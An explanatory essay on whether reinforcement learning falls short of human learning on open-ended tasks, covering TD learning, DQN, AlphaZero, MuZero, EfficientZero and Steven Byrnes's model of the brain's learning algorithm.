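# Why reinforcement learning falls short of human-like learning on open-ended tasks, and whether it still does

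## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring more reward, a number that its designers attach to outcomes. Its best-known successes are in games. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, using only the rules and the result of each game, and became better than the best human players. By contrast, people who found companies go years with almost nothing that resembles a score, yet some of them succeed. During those years the product is half built, most early customers say no, and it may take a decade to find out whether the idea was any good.

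The claim is that existing forms of RL fall short of human learning on open-ended tasks such as founding a company, however well they play chess.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, gave the company example in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He wrote that existing AI systems were nowhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of revenue a year without a human stepping in. People have built such companies without an outside intelligence handing them tasks and holding the project together. But almost every individual person would fail this test too, and companies are the work of groups, so the fair comparison is between groups of people and groups of AI agents. Byrnes also wrote this in June 2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

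### Four meanings of "underperforms"

People who argue about whether RL underperforms are often measuring different things. They use at least four measures: final skill, how much experience a learner needs, the range of tasks it can do, and its ability to carry out a long project unaided. A system can be far ahead of people on one of these measures and far behind on another.

Final skill means how good the system is after training, whatever the training required. By this measure, machines surpassed people at chess long ago, and they have since begun to do so at tasks much less like games. In 2026, a language model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an old problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Byrnes's *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) discusses this result among other machine-made ones. Anyone who claims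 that RL "can't match people" in final skill has to specify the task.

Learners also differ in how much experience they need, and researchers call a learner sample-efficient if it needs little. In The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, Kurenkov (2018) argues that most RL programs learn like someone whose friend teaches them a board game by explaining the legal moves but not the aim. That person loses for weeks and barely wins a game after thousands of attempts. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing forerunner of AlphaZero, needed millions of games to reach a rating that he thinks most people would have almost immediately. But those people have heard the rules and played other games before, so the gap reflects both how well each learner learns and how much it knew at the start.

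The claim also concerns the range of tasks a single system can handle. The AlphaZero method worked for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but a network trained on one of them is no use at the others. Kurenkov lists this narrowness among the drawbacks of learning every skill from scratch. The complaint is fair for programs of that type but much weaker for language models, since a single one can write code, summarise a contract and discuss Go.

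The company example is about carrying out a long project unaided. The natural measure is how far a system gets before a person has to correct its course, supply the next subgoal or notice that the plan no longer makes sense. High skill at each piece of the work doesn't guarantee a good result, because someone still has to decide what the pieces are.

### The parts of a learner

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, divides an RL system into a policy, a reward signal, a value function and, optionally, a model of the environment.

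A policy determines how actions are chosen by giving the probability of each available action in every situation, or state. *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (Sen, Panda and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for beginners, uses the example of a robot on a strip of nine cells with the goal in the middle one. The robot can step left or right, losing 1 point for each step and gaining 5 for reaching the goal. Its starting policy is "always go right", which works from the four cells to the left of the goal. From the four cells to the right, the policy sends the robot to the far end of the strip, where it keeps pushing against the edge and loses a point each time. Learning means changing the policy so that the robot no longer gets stuck there.

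Reward is what the robot gets now. A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state or plan over the longer run. For example, a position one cell from the goal gives no reward but has a high value.

When a value function helps to train a policy, engineers call the value function the critic, the policy the actor, and the pair an actor-critic. *Reinforcement Learning for Grade Schoolers* (Gwern, 2026) explains the pair as two brains, with the actor playing a game while the critic watches and predicts whether the actor will win. If the actor wins a game that the critic expected it to lose, training strengthens whatever was active in the actor, and if it unexpectedly loses, training weakens whatever was active. Results that the critic predicted correctly change the actor very little.

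Gwern's version gets its training signal only when the game is over. Most actor-critics get one during the game from the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the gap between the critic's estimate and a better estimate available one step later. If a chess critic gives a position a 50 percent chance of winning and one move later gives 70 percent, the difference is a training signal.

A world model predicts what follows from an action. An agent may learn it, or the designers may supply it, as they do with the rules of chess. Learning or choosing actions is model-based if it uses a world model and model-free if it doesn't. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment meant to tell the two apart in people. Participants first choose between two options. Each option usually leads to its own second choice but occasionally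 to the other option's, and the second choice may win them money. If someone wins after an option leads to the less usual second choice, a model-free learner will tend to repeat the first choice, because money followed it. A model-based learner will tend to switch, because the other option usually leads to the second choice that won the money. People did a mixture of both, although later studies dispute how cleanly the behaviour separates the two.

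A single system can combine all of these parts. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, in a passage that Bownds reproduces, describes Dreamer, a system that learned a wide range of control tasks. In Dreamer, a world model predicts the outcomes of possible actions, a critic network estimates the value of each outcome, and an actor network picks the action. Engineers have therefore already built a model-based actor-critic, and if the brain is one too, the interesting question is what kind it is.

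### How news of a reward travels

Take a corridor of three rooms, A, B and C, with a goal beyond C. The learner walks from A to the goal, and each complete walk is one episode. The step from C into the goal pays a reward of 1 and the other steps pay 0. The critic holds a value $V$ for each room, all of them starting at 0, and the goal has value 0 because nothing comes after it. After each step from a room $s$ to the next place $s'$ with reward $r$, the critic computes the TD error

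$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

and then changes its estimate by a fraction of that error:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount, which makes a reward worth a little less for each step into the future, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

In the first episode, the steps from A to B and from B to C produce no error, since the rewards and the critic's value estimates are all zero. The last step produces an error of 1, and V(C) rises to 0.5. In the second episode, the step from B to C still gives no reward, but it now leads to a room with a value of 0.5. The error at B is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so V(B) becomes 0.225, while V(C) rises to 0.75. V(A) first changes in the third episode, when the error at A is 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.20, and V(A) becomes about 0.10.

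| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After episode 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After episode 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| In the long run | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The reward's effect on the value estimates moves back one step per episode. In a corridor of $n$ rooms, the estimated value of the first room stays at 0 until episode $n$, when it becomes $\alpha^n\gamma^{n-1}$. With ten rooms, that is about 0.0004, while the correct value is 0.39.

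In the second episode, the learner received no reward at room B, but the TD error there was positive. An actor-critic would use that error to make "step forward" more likely at B. In this way, the critic helps with credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. The critic doesn't help a learner that has never reached the goal. If the learner can also turn back, and wanders without ever getting past C, every error is 0 and neither the critic nor the actor changes.

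The corridor example uses the simplest version of the method. Faster versions pass reward information back over many steps at once or replay old episodes from memory. A learner can also learn faster with a world model. If it knows where each step leads and has seen the reward once, it can simulate the walk and calculate room A's value of 0.81 without any more walking.

Simulation takes more computation as the horizon grows, where the horizon is the number of steps over which a learner must judge its actions. With $K$ options at each of $N$ decisions there are $K^N$ possible sequences, as Kuperwajs and colleagues point out. With three options, ten decisions make 59,049 sequences and twenty make about 3.5 billion. People don't check them all. In one experiment in the review, participants moved through a network of choices in which the best route required accepting large losses early on. They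 followed several branches in their heads, dropped the ones that looked bad, and broke the task into subtasks. Planning the large steps first and filling in the small ones afterwards is called hierarchical planning. Founders often do this when they plan to get a prototype, then a customer, then money.

### What makes a task open-ended

An open-ended task has no fixed list of moves, no complete automatic score and no set end. Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) gives two good examples: founding, growing and staffing innovative companies for years, and inventing new scientific paradigms. Chess and Go meet no part of this definition. Kurenkov puts Go in the easiest category of AI problems, partly because the player can see everything, nothing is random, and games take little compute to simulate and are easy to score.

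AlphaZero could play millions of games of chess and have each one scored without error. A founder gets a handful of attempts at most, each lasting years, and the measures of success are unreliable. For example, a company can raise its revenue for a while by doing things that will ruin the business. Sparse reward, meaning reward that arrives rarely and often only when the task is done, can't explain the whole difference, because chess also gives only one result, after dozens of moves.

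Many tasks fall in between. Nobody can list in advance all the steps that might help prove a theorem, but a computer can fully check a finished formal proof. Much programming is similar, as long as the tests are good. Success on these tasks is evidence that a system can carry out long chains of reasoning, but weaker evidence that it could decide which theorem deserves five years of work.

Such checkable tasks matter because of how companies now train language models. Engineers first pretrain a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next piece of text well across a vast body of writing, mostly from the internet. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply RL, in the sequence that the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* describes. During RL, the model produces many attempts at a task, people or programs score them, and training makes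 the better-scoring attempts more likely.

### Where the main views part

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet, and he describes brain-like AI as roughly an actor-critic model-based RL agent. He expects that language models will never carry out projects like the company, even with further advances in their training.

A second camp also doubts that language models are the route to general intelligence, but thinks engineers already know roughly what to build instead, namely agents that learn a world model from experience and plan with it. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who now has a company called AMI Labs. Byrnes's *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026) lists AMI Labs, David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and Richard Sutton's Oak Lab among the efforts to reach general intelligence through RL and search,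 though their designs may differ.

The third view is that language models trained with RL are closing the gap, and that continuing this approach, with improvements, may be enough. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* defends a weaker, related view. It argues that extrapolating from the scaling of current language models gives the best forecast, and that this may hold even if a new paradigm is necessary.

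These camps disagree on several questions that evidence can help answer. One is whether people learn quickly because of their method or because of what they already know. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* compares a teenager, who learns to drive in a few dozen hours, with self-driving systems, which train on billions of miles. In a reply, Byrnes agrees that this comparison is unfair because the teenager also brings a lifetime of experience, but he says his own argument rests on AI not yet being general. A similar dispute concerns how much of language models' ability comes from imitating human text and how much comes from RL.

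Researchers also disagree about whether known methods of credit assignment and hierarchical planning will extend from tasks that take hours to tasks that take years, or whether something is missing. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, so what it learns during a project has to fit in its current input or in notes it can reread. Some researchers think that is enough. Sutton and his Oak Lab co-founder Khurram Javed want systems that keep learning as they act. Their interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* includes an objection to the phrase "continual learning", on the grounds that all learning is continual.

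## How reinforcement learning masters games such as chess and Pac-Man

Four programs show how RL came to beat people at games. DQN learned Atari video games without a world model. AlphaZero planned with the rules of chess, and MuZero planned with a model it had learned. EfficientZero, a version of MuZero, needed only two hours of play.

### DQN

DQN, short for deep Q-network, is a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. For each situation $s$ and action $a$, its neural network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the reward that will follow if the agent takes that action and plays well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one. DQN is model-free because it doesn't predict the next screen. It also has no separate actor, since it chooses actions directly from these estimates.

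Training works much as it did in the corridor, except that the estimates are for actions instead of rooms. Suppose the network gives "left" a Q of 5. The agent goes left, collects a reward of 1, and reaches a place where the best action has a Q of 6. With a discount of 0.9, a better estimate for "left" is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so training moves the network's output from 5 towards 6.4. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the method, describes storing such steps in a pool and training on random draws from it. This lets the network learn from each step many times and avoids long runs of nearly identical frames. Kumaran and Hassabis report in *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) that performance dropped severely when DeepMind's researchers switched off this replay of stored steps.

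DQN used the same network design and settings for 49 Atari games, and beat earlier machine learning methods in 43 of them. On a scale where random play is 0 and a professional human games tester is 100 percent, which later Atari papers also use, it scored above 75 percent in more than half of the 49 games. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball would bounce around behind them. The benefit comes only later, so a model-free agent can act for fairly distant rewards if its Q estimates are good.

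DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 925 hours of play, according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021).

### AlphaZero and the search rule

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues observed in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) that model-free methods did well at Atari but remained far behind the best programs at chess and Go. Chess and Go need precise lookahead. AlphaZero looks ahead using a tree search, with the rules of the game as an exact world model. A neural network with two outputs guides the search. The actor output gives a probability for each move, and the critic output predicts the result of the game.

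Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows moves through the positions that the search has already explored until it comes to a new one. The critic evaluates the new position, and the program averages that value into the record of every move on the path. At each position along the way, the simulation picks the move $a$ with the highest

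$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $s$ is the position and $Q(s,a)$ is the average value that simulations have found after playing $a$ there, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. (In DQN, the network outputs Q directly.) $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the actor gives the move before any search. $N(s,a)$ counts how often simulations have tried the move, and $N(s)$ is the total for all moves from that position. $c$ sets the weight of the second term. In MuZero's version of the rule, $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows to only about 1.29 after 800 visits.

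The first term favours moves that have worked well. The second favours moves that the actor gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often.

An example position has two possible moves and 100 simulations so far. Values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, the actor gives each move a probability of 0.5, and $c$ is 1.25.

| | Q | Visits | Second term | Total |
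|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.60 | 80 | 1.25 × 0.5 × 10 / 81 = 0.077 | 0.677 |
| Move B | 0.40 | 20 | 1.25 × 0.5 × 10 / 21 = 0.298 | 0.698 |

The search tries B, although A looks much better so far. Suppose this simulation ends in a bad position worth 0.1. B's average drops to 0.386, its visits rise to 21, and its total falls to 0.671. A's total is now 0.678, so the next simulation tries A. If the actor had given A a probability of 0.9 and B only 0.1, the totals at the start would have been 0.74 and 0.46, and the search would have stayed with A. A good actor thus keeps the search from wasting time on hopeless moves.

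The search also produces the training data. If 640 of the 800 simulations begin with A and 160 with B, training pushes the actor towards probabilities of 80 percent for A and 20 percent for B. When the game ends, training pushes the critic's prediction for each position towards the actual result. The next search starts with a better actor and a better critic. Since AlphaZero plays both sides with its latest network, it can repeat this cycle without human games.

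For chess, the cycle ran for 44 million games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). It took nine hours because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated games in parallel. A professional who plays five games a day would need about 24,000 years to play as many. In the full evaluation, the program played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *AlphaZero*, 2018).

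AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its judgement of positions made up for searching far fewer of them. People search even less than AlphaZero. DeepMind estimates that a grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision, while AlphaZero considers tens of thousands.

### MuZero

To play Ms. Pac-Man, AlphaZero would need an exact simulator of the game to search through. MuZero instead learns a model and runs almost the same search inside it.

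One part of its network turns recent screens or board positions into a block of numbers called a hidden state. A second part uses a hidden state and a possible action to predict the next hidden state and the reward. A third gives move probabilities and a value for any hidden state. The search can then use the model to predict the results of a sequence such as "left, left, up" without playing those moves in the game.

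Training runs the model forward five steps from a moment in a recorded game and compares only three predictions with what happened: the reward, the value, and the probabilities that the search recommended. The hidden state therefore doesn't have to look like the screen, and the model can ignore the colour of a wall if it never affects any of the three. This saves a lot of capacity compared with predicting every pixel.

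Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, it scored 243,401, compared with 6,952 for the human tester. It had trained on 20 billion frames, equal to more than ten years of nonstop play at the game's normal speed.

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how much MuZero's performance depended on its model of the game. On Ms. Pac-Man, they replaced its training objective with a model-free one like DQN's, while keeping the network size and amount of training the same. The model-free version learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score, so planning helped a great deal during training.

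In Atari, planning helped much less once training was over. Performance levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and MuZero already played well with just one, when it was only following the actor. In Go, the finished program kept getting stronger with longer searches, even ones up to a hundred times as long as those in training. The MuZero paper suggests that the actor had absorbed most of the benefit of the search, and that the Atari model was probably less accurate than the Go one.

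### EfficientZero and the two-hour test

Training an agent on ten years of Ms. Pac-Man is unlike how people learn, so researchers built a benchmark called Atari 100k. It gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. The human scores used for comparison come from people who also had about two hours to get used to each game.

MuZero does badly under this limit, with a median of 23 percent of the human level. Ye and colleagues made three changes to it and called the result EfficientZero:

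- After each real step, training compares the hidden state that the model predicted with the one that the network computes from the actual next screen. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step, where the reward gives it only one.
- The model predicts the total reward over the next few steps, and not the reward at each step. In Pong, it is easy to see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball but hard to say on exactly which frame the point will be lost.
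- Recorded games become misleading as the agent improves, because a weaker version of it played them. EfficientZero uses a shorter stretch of rewards from older games and estimates the rest with a fresh search.

EfficientZero reached a median of 109 percent and a mean of 194 percent of the human score, which it beat in 14 of the 26 games. DQN's median on the same games was 96 percent with 500 times as much data. The comparison of predicted and actual states mattered most, since EfficientZero's median fell to 34 percent without it.

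The mean is inflated by a few games. EfficientZero scored 414 in Breakout, where the human score is 30. In Ms. Pac-Man it hardly improved on the MuZero baseline:

| Ms. Pac-Man | Amount of play | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | none | 307 |
| MuZero, two-hour limit | 2 hours | 1,266 |
| EfficientZero | 2 hours | 1,281 |
| Human tester | about 2 hours | 6,952 |
| R2D2, a model-free agent | 37.5 billion frames | 42,282 |
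| MuZero | 20 billion frames | 243,401 |

On this game, RL is far worse than people after two hours of play but far better after years of it.

The human score is also a rough measure. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains that researchers keep using reference values from the DQN work. When games of Ms. Pac-Man began from positions taken from expert play, the human score was 15,375, more than twice the usual figure. The choice of games matters too, because the benchmark leaves out those where even the first reward is very hard to find, as the essay *EfficientZero* points out. The essay adds, in the agent's favour, that EfficientZero started from random weights, while the people had years of experience of the world.

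Later agents have improved on EfficientZero in some games, but which agent is best depends on the measure. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) introduced BBF, a model-free agent that beat EfficientZero at Alien, Boxing and Battle Zone but lost to it at Asterix and Breakout. BBF exceeded the human score in 12 games, and EfficientZero did so in 14. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) beat DreamerV3, a version of Dreamer, by a large margin when both had little data.

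The newest results are in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026). Its agent, MeanQ-BBF, scored 1,204 in Alien, a maze game a lot like Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 1,118 for DreamerV3, 1,183 for the agent in *NASDAQ* (2026), and 7,128 for humans. EfficientZero scored 809 in 2021, so in five years agents trained on two hours of play have improved from about 8 percent of the human level in this game to about 15 percent. MuZero scored more than 740,000 with 20 billion frames, so RL can learn the game, but these methods need more than two hours of play to do it.

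### The contrast isn't "model-based or not"

Like Dreamer, AlphaZero and MuZero combine a world model, an actor and a critic. The critic trains the actor through the search, because its estimates determine which moves the search visits most, and the actor learns to match those visit counts. Byrnes's description of brain-like AI fits MuZero quite well. MuZero has a world model too, so if people can do something on a long project that it can't, the difference must lie in what the model covers, the scale of the planning, the source of the reward, or whether learning continues.

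MuZero's model covers one game, and only the parts of it that help predict reward, value and good moves. If the designers changed what earned points in Ms. Pac-Man, the model might well lack information the new task needed. By contrast, a founder's knowledge of people and money was useful for other things before the company existed and will still be useful if the company changes its product.

The scale of planning is also very different. In Atari, MuZero chooses an action every four frames, or about 15 times a second, and discounts future reward by a factor of 0.997 per choice. A reward one minute away counts for about 7 percent as much as an immediate one, and a reward ten minutes away counts for almost nothing. Engineers can choose a different discount, but the search still plans one joystick action at a time. No step in the search represents a plan like "clear the left side of the maze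 first", let alone a business plan like "find a customer before hiring".

MuZero's reward comes from the game's score, whereas someone starting a company has to decide along the way what counts as progress, and may decide wrongly.

Learning also stops when training ends. DeepMind trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps and then tested the finished network. In its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero still searched before each move, but losing a game didn't change how it played the next one. A person who lost the same way twice would probably try something else.

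### What games supply

The four programs also benefit from five things that games provide and open-ended tasks mostly lack: free restarts, a fixed set of moves, a score, an opponent of matched strength, and a simulator that is exact or easy to learn. Chess has all five, and Ms. Pac-Man has all but the matched opponent.

A learner can restart a game as often as it needs to. On the two-hour benchmark, where restarts are scarce, MuZero's score in Ms. Pac-Man falls from 243,401 to 1,266, and EfficientZero's improvements barely raise it. Restarts are even more useful when the learner doesn't have to go back to the beginning. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) started an agent from positions saved during human play. It did substantially better than earlier methods at two of the hardest Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge and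 Private Eye. By contrast, a founder who makes a bad hire can't return to the day before and try again with someone else.

Chess and Atari games have a fixed set of moves. AlphaZero's actor assigns a probability to each of 4,672 possible chess moves, and Atari games have at most 18 actions. The search rule needs a probability and a visit count for every move. If the possible moves were all the emails someone could write to an investor, almost every count would stay at zero, and the search would have too few results to compute useful averages.

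Even robot control is difficult for this method. Ye and colleagues had to divide each continuous control into five settings, so one joint has five possible actions, six joints have 15,625 combinations, and twenty have about 95 trillion. They therefore tested only robots with few controls. *EfficientZero V2* extends the method to harder control tasks, so this limit isn't fundamental. But a search that can't consider every action needs a way to propose good ones, and in an open-ended task, proposing them may be most of the difficulty.

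AlphaZero needs a score, the result at the end of the game. Without it, the critic would have nothing correct to learn from. The search would then favour moves the critic happened to overrate, and the actor would learn to copy them.

Some Atari games have a milder version of the problem, in which the score exists but rarely changes. In Private Eye, the human score is 69,571, while EfficientZero scored 97 and MuZero scored 15,300 even after 20 billion frames. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. In Ms. Pac-Man, by contrast, eating dots earns points almost immediately, so even a terrible player finds out that some moves are better than others.

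AlphaZero plays against itself, so its opponent is always exactly as good as it is. If it had instead played only Stockfish from the first day, when its moves were still random, it would have lost essentially every game. The critic would have learned to predict a loss from every position, and no move would have looked better than any other. AlphaZero would have learned just as little from an opponent that always lost.

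This follows from the training rule, but Silver and colleagues didn't test it. An older program they describe, KnightCap, suggests a way around the problem. It reached the level of a human chess master by training against a strong computer opponent, but its programmers had first given it sensible values for the pieces. So a learner that already knows something can learn from a much stronger opponent. New companies need a similar head start, because the established firms in their market are already skilled.

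AlphaZero uses an exact simulator, built from the rules, to work out where each move leads, which moves are legal and when the game is over. MuZero shows that an exact simulator isn't necessary, which is evidence against the view that RL works only where engineers can write down the rules. But MuZero learned its model from a huge amount of experience. With only two hours of play, a poor model greatly reduces performance. When Ye and colleagues removed the training that compares predicted and actual states, they couldn't reconstruct recognisable screens from the model's predictions of even the next few steps, and performance fell by more than half.

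Errors also build up as a plan gets longer. If a model were right 99 percent of the time at each step, and its mistakes were independent, it would get a hundred steps in a row right only about 37 percent of the time. MuZero's model is also deterministic, so it predicts a single outcome for each action. Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance events to future work, and they say the method doesn't directly handle games such as poker, where players can't see each other's cards. Chance and hidden information are both common in business. A founder who wants to know how customers will react to a higher price has to guess or try it, and trying it may take months and drive some customers away.

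## The view that the brain runs a different and better learning algorithm

MuZero has a world model, an actor and a critic, but it plans one joystick action at a time, and its reward is an externally defined score. Steven Byrnes thinks the human brain has the same parts but connects them in a way that avoids both limits. In his account, the brain judges whole thoughts, such as "I'll go to the gym", and computes its own rewards, partly from what the person is thinking about.

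Byrnes, a physicist by training, studies brain algorithms and AI safety at Astera, a research organisation. He published a new version of his account in January 2026. He presents it as his current view and jokes that neuroscience never has a consensus.

His claim that the brain does model-based RL is quite modest. People can predict that jumping in a lake will make them wet. A child who touches a hot stove learns not to do it again, and uses what she knows about stoves to stay away from them. Hardly anyone would dispute this. The controversial claims are that the parts fit together in a particular way, that the resulting learner is far better than any that engineers have built, and that its core is fairly simple.

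### A decision between the gym and the café

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts life with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and runs instincts such as hunger and fear.

The Learning Subsystem contains a Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, which serves as both the actor and the world model. It also contains the critics, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors and places mostly in the striatum and nearby regions. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, and each learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem. One predicts a sweet taste, another goosebumps, and another crying. Another predicts valence, the brain's overall estimate of how good or bad a thought is.

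Suppose a woman leaves work hungry and thinks, "I'm going to the gym." Her world model limits what she can think at this point. She can imagine being on a treadmill, but she can't make herself see one in front of her.

The Thought Assessors turn the thought into a scorecard: physical effort soon, no food for an hour, valence slightly positive. This translation lets the hardwired part of the brain respond to a learned idea. Evolution could build in responses to effort and food, but not to gyms, because there were none.

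The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information, such as her blood sugar, and returns a verdict. It often passes the valence guess through unchanged, but can override it. She is hungry and the scorecard predicts no food, so the verdict is negative. The thought fades, and the Thought Generator produces another, "What if I went to the café?" The scorecard now predicts something sweet within minutes, and the verdict is positive. This thought persists, starts to control her legs, and leads to further thoughts, such as which street to take.

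If the café is closed, the sweet taste never comes. The Assessor that predicted it corrects its estimate, and the Thought Generator becomes less likely to suggest that café at that hour.

She compares the two plans one after the other. Byrnes thinks this is unavoidable, because a thought is a pattern of activity across much of the cortex, and two such patterns would interfere with each other. Smaller options can still compete simultaneously as a single thought forms.

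Experimenters can observe the override's effects. In the Dead Sea salt experiment, rats learned that a cue came before a mouthful of disgustingly salty water, and they avoided the cue. The experimenters then deprived them of salt. When the cue next appeared, the rats went eagerly towards it, although they had not yet tasted the water while short of salt. A critic that stored only one number for the cue would still have rated it as bad until new experience changed that number. In Byrnes's account, the valence guess was still "bad", but another Assessor predicted salt, and the Steering Subsystem responded to that prediction because the body needed salt.

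Textbook RL usually assumes that reward depends only on the environment's state and the agent's action. In Byrnes's account of the brain, reward also depends on what the animal is thinking, which is one reason he says the brain's algorithm probably isn't textbook actor-critic RL.

### Judging whole thoughts

If the café is a twenty-minute walk away, getting there would take 18,000 choices at MuZero's Atari rate of about 15 a second. A search over single moves can't plan that far ahead in any reasonable number of simulations. If Byrnes is right, the brain treats "I'm going to the café" as a single thought and judges it once. The same mechanism can judge "I'm going to lift this cup" and "I'm going to start a company", which are also single thoughts, even though lifting the cup takes a second and starting the company takes ten years.

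The details come later, as further thoughts. Once the thought "start a company" is accepted, it leads to "find a co-founder", which leads to "write to Maria", and each of these is evaluated separately. This produces hierarchical planning without a separate planner for each level. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, has to go through every move along the way.

Byrnes accepts that most research papers on model-based RL use methods that simulate the future one time step at a time. He attributes this to groupthink among researchers, and doubts that step-by-step simulation is part of the brain's basic design, although people may learn it as a technique.

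Judging whole thoughts saves a great deal of searching, but the judgments have to be good. AlphaZero could search far fewer positions than Stockfish because its critic had learned from millions of finished games. Someone who has never started a company has no comparable experience to learn from. Her Assessors have to generalise from familiar parts of the idea, such as working with friends or running out of money, and their judgments may be badly wrong. This moves most of the difficulty from the search to the critic and the world model, and Byrnes's account doesn't specify the learning rules that would make them good enough.

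### The argument for a simple core

In *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* (2026), Byrnes estimates that only about 0.2 percent of the neurons in the central nervous system handle physical input and output, such as detecting light or contracting muscles. He claims that a fast enough computer with the right program could in principle replace the other 99.8 percent without making the person less competent. A computer couldn't replace a spleen this way, because a spleen's job isn't to process information. One commenter objected that this only applies a well-known thesis about computation to the brain. That seems right. The argument supports the existence of some algorithm, but that algorithm might be enormously complicated, or far too slow on any computer that people can build.

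*Foom & Doom 1* gives separate arguments that the brain's learning algorithm is fairly simple. The first is based on the structure of the cortex, which consists of roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers. Byrnes thinks the cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and learns vision, language, movement and reasoning. Dozens of theories about the layers contradict each other. He argues that someone could turn a correct and complete theory into a simulation with all the abilities of a real cortex, whereas the existing simulations are toys. So the cortex shows that a learning algorithm that can found companies is possible, though nobody knows how it works.

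The second argument is that the genome, which has to hold the brain's design, is too small to contain anything like what an adult knows, so most of that knowledge must come from learning. The genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, while a language model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes. Byrnes adds that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and that people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the savannah.

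But 750 megabytes is a very loose limit. MuZero's learning method can be described in a tiny fraction of that, so the genome has room for an algorithm much more complicated than anything in a textbook. A short program can also be very hard to find. Byrnes's *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* cites an estimate that evolution used about as much computation as training the language model GPT-5 a quadrillion times, counting all the brains in the history of life. Byrnes uses this estimate to explain how evolution found the human reward system, but it also applies to the learning algorithm.

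The rest of the brain may also be less simple than the cortex. An Asterisk essay sympathetic to Byrnes describes a 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that the cortex is a generic learner with an elaborate, innate teacher. On that view, engineers who discovered how the cortex learns might find that the same algorithm learned little of use without the teacher. Human babies, for instance, pay special attention to faces and voices, which determines what they have a chance to learn from.

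Byrnes's third argument is that people can invent things without outside training data. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* points out that humans developed language, science and industry without examples from outside humanity to copy. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created a new sign language within a generation. Byrnes says a language model that started from random weights and saw no grammatical text would never do this.

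Byrnes thinks the difference comes from how people imitate each other. When a language model in pretraining sees that the next letter is "a", training makes it more likely to output "a" in that context, so observing something and doing it are the same operation. He argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that they are different for people, because predicting the sound of someone's voice doesn't tell you which commands to send to your own mouth. People copy others when they want to. You may try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, but be put off if someone you despise does. On this view, all human action comes from RL and planning, and even the wish to imitate comes from reward.

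In a discussion below the essay on ruthless AI, Byrnes proposed a thought experiment about sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to see whether they had invented new sciences. He thinks current models would fail, partly because they have no reliable way of choosing which new ideas to keep. A commenter replied that a really good imitator of people would invent things, since people invent things. The commenter also wondered whether competent adults who forgot everything after an hour could still make progress by taking obsessive notes.

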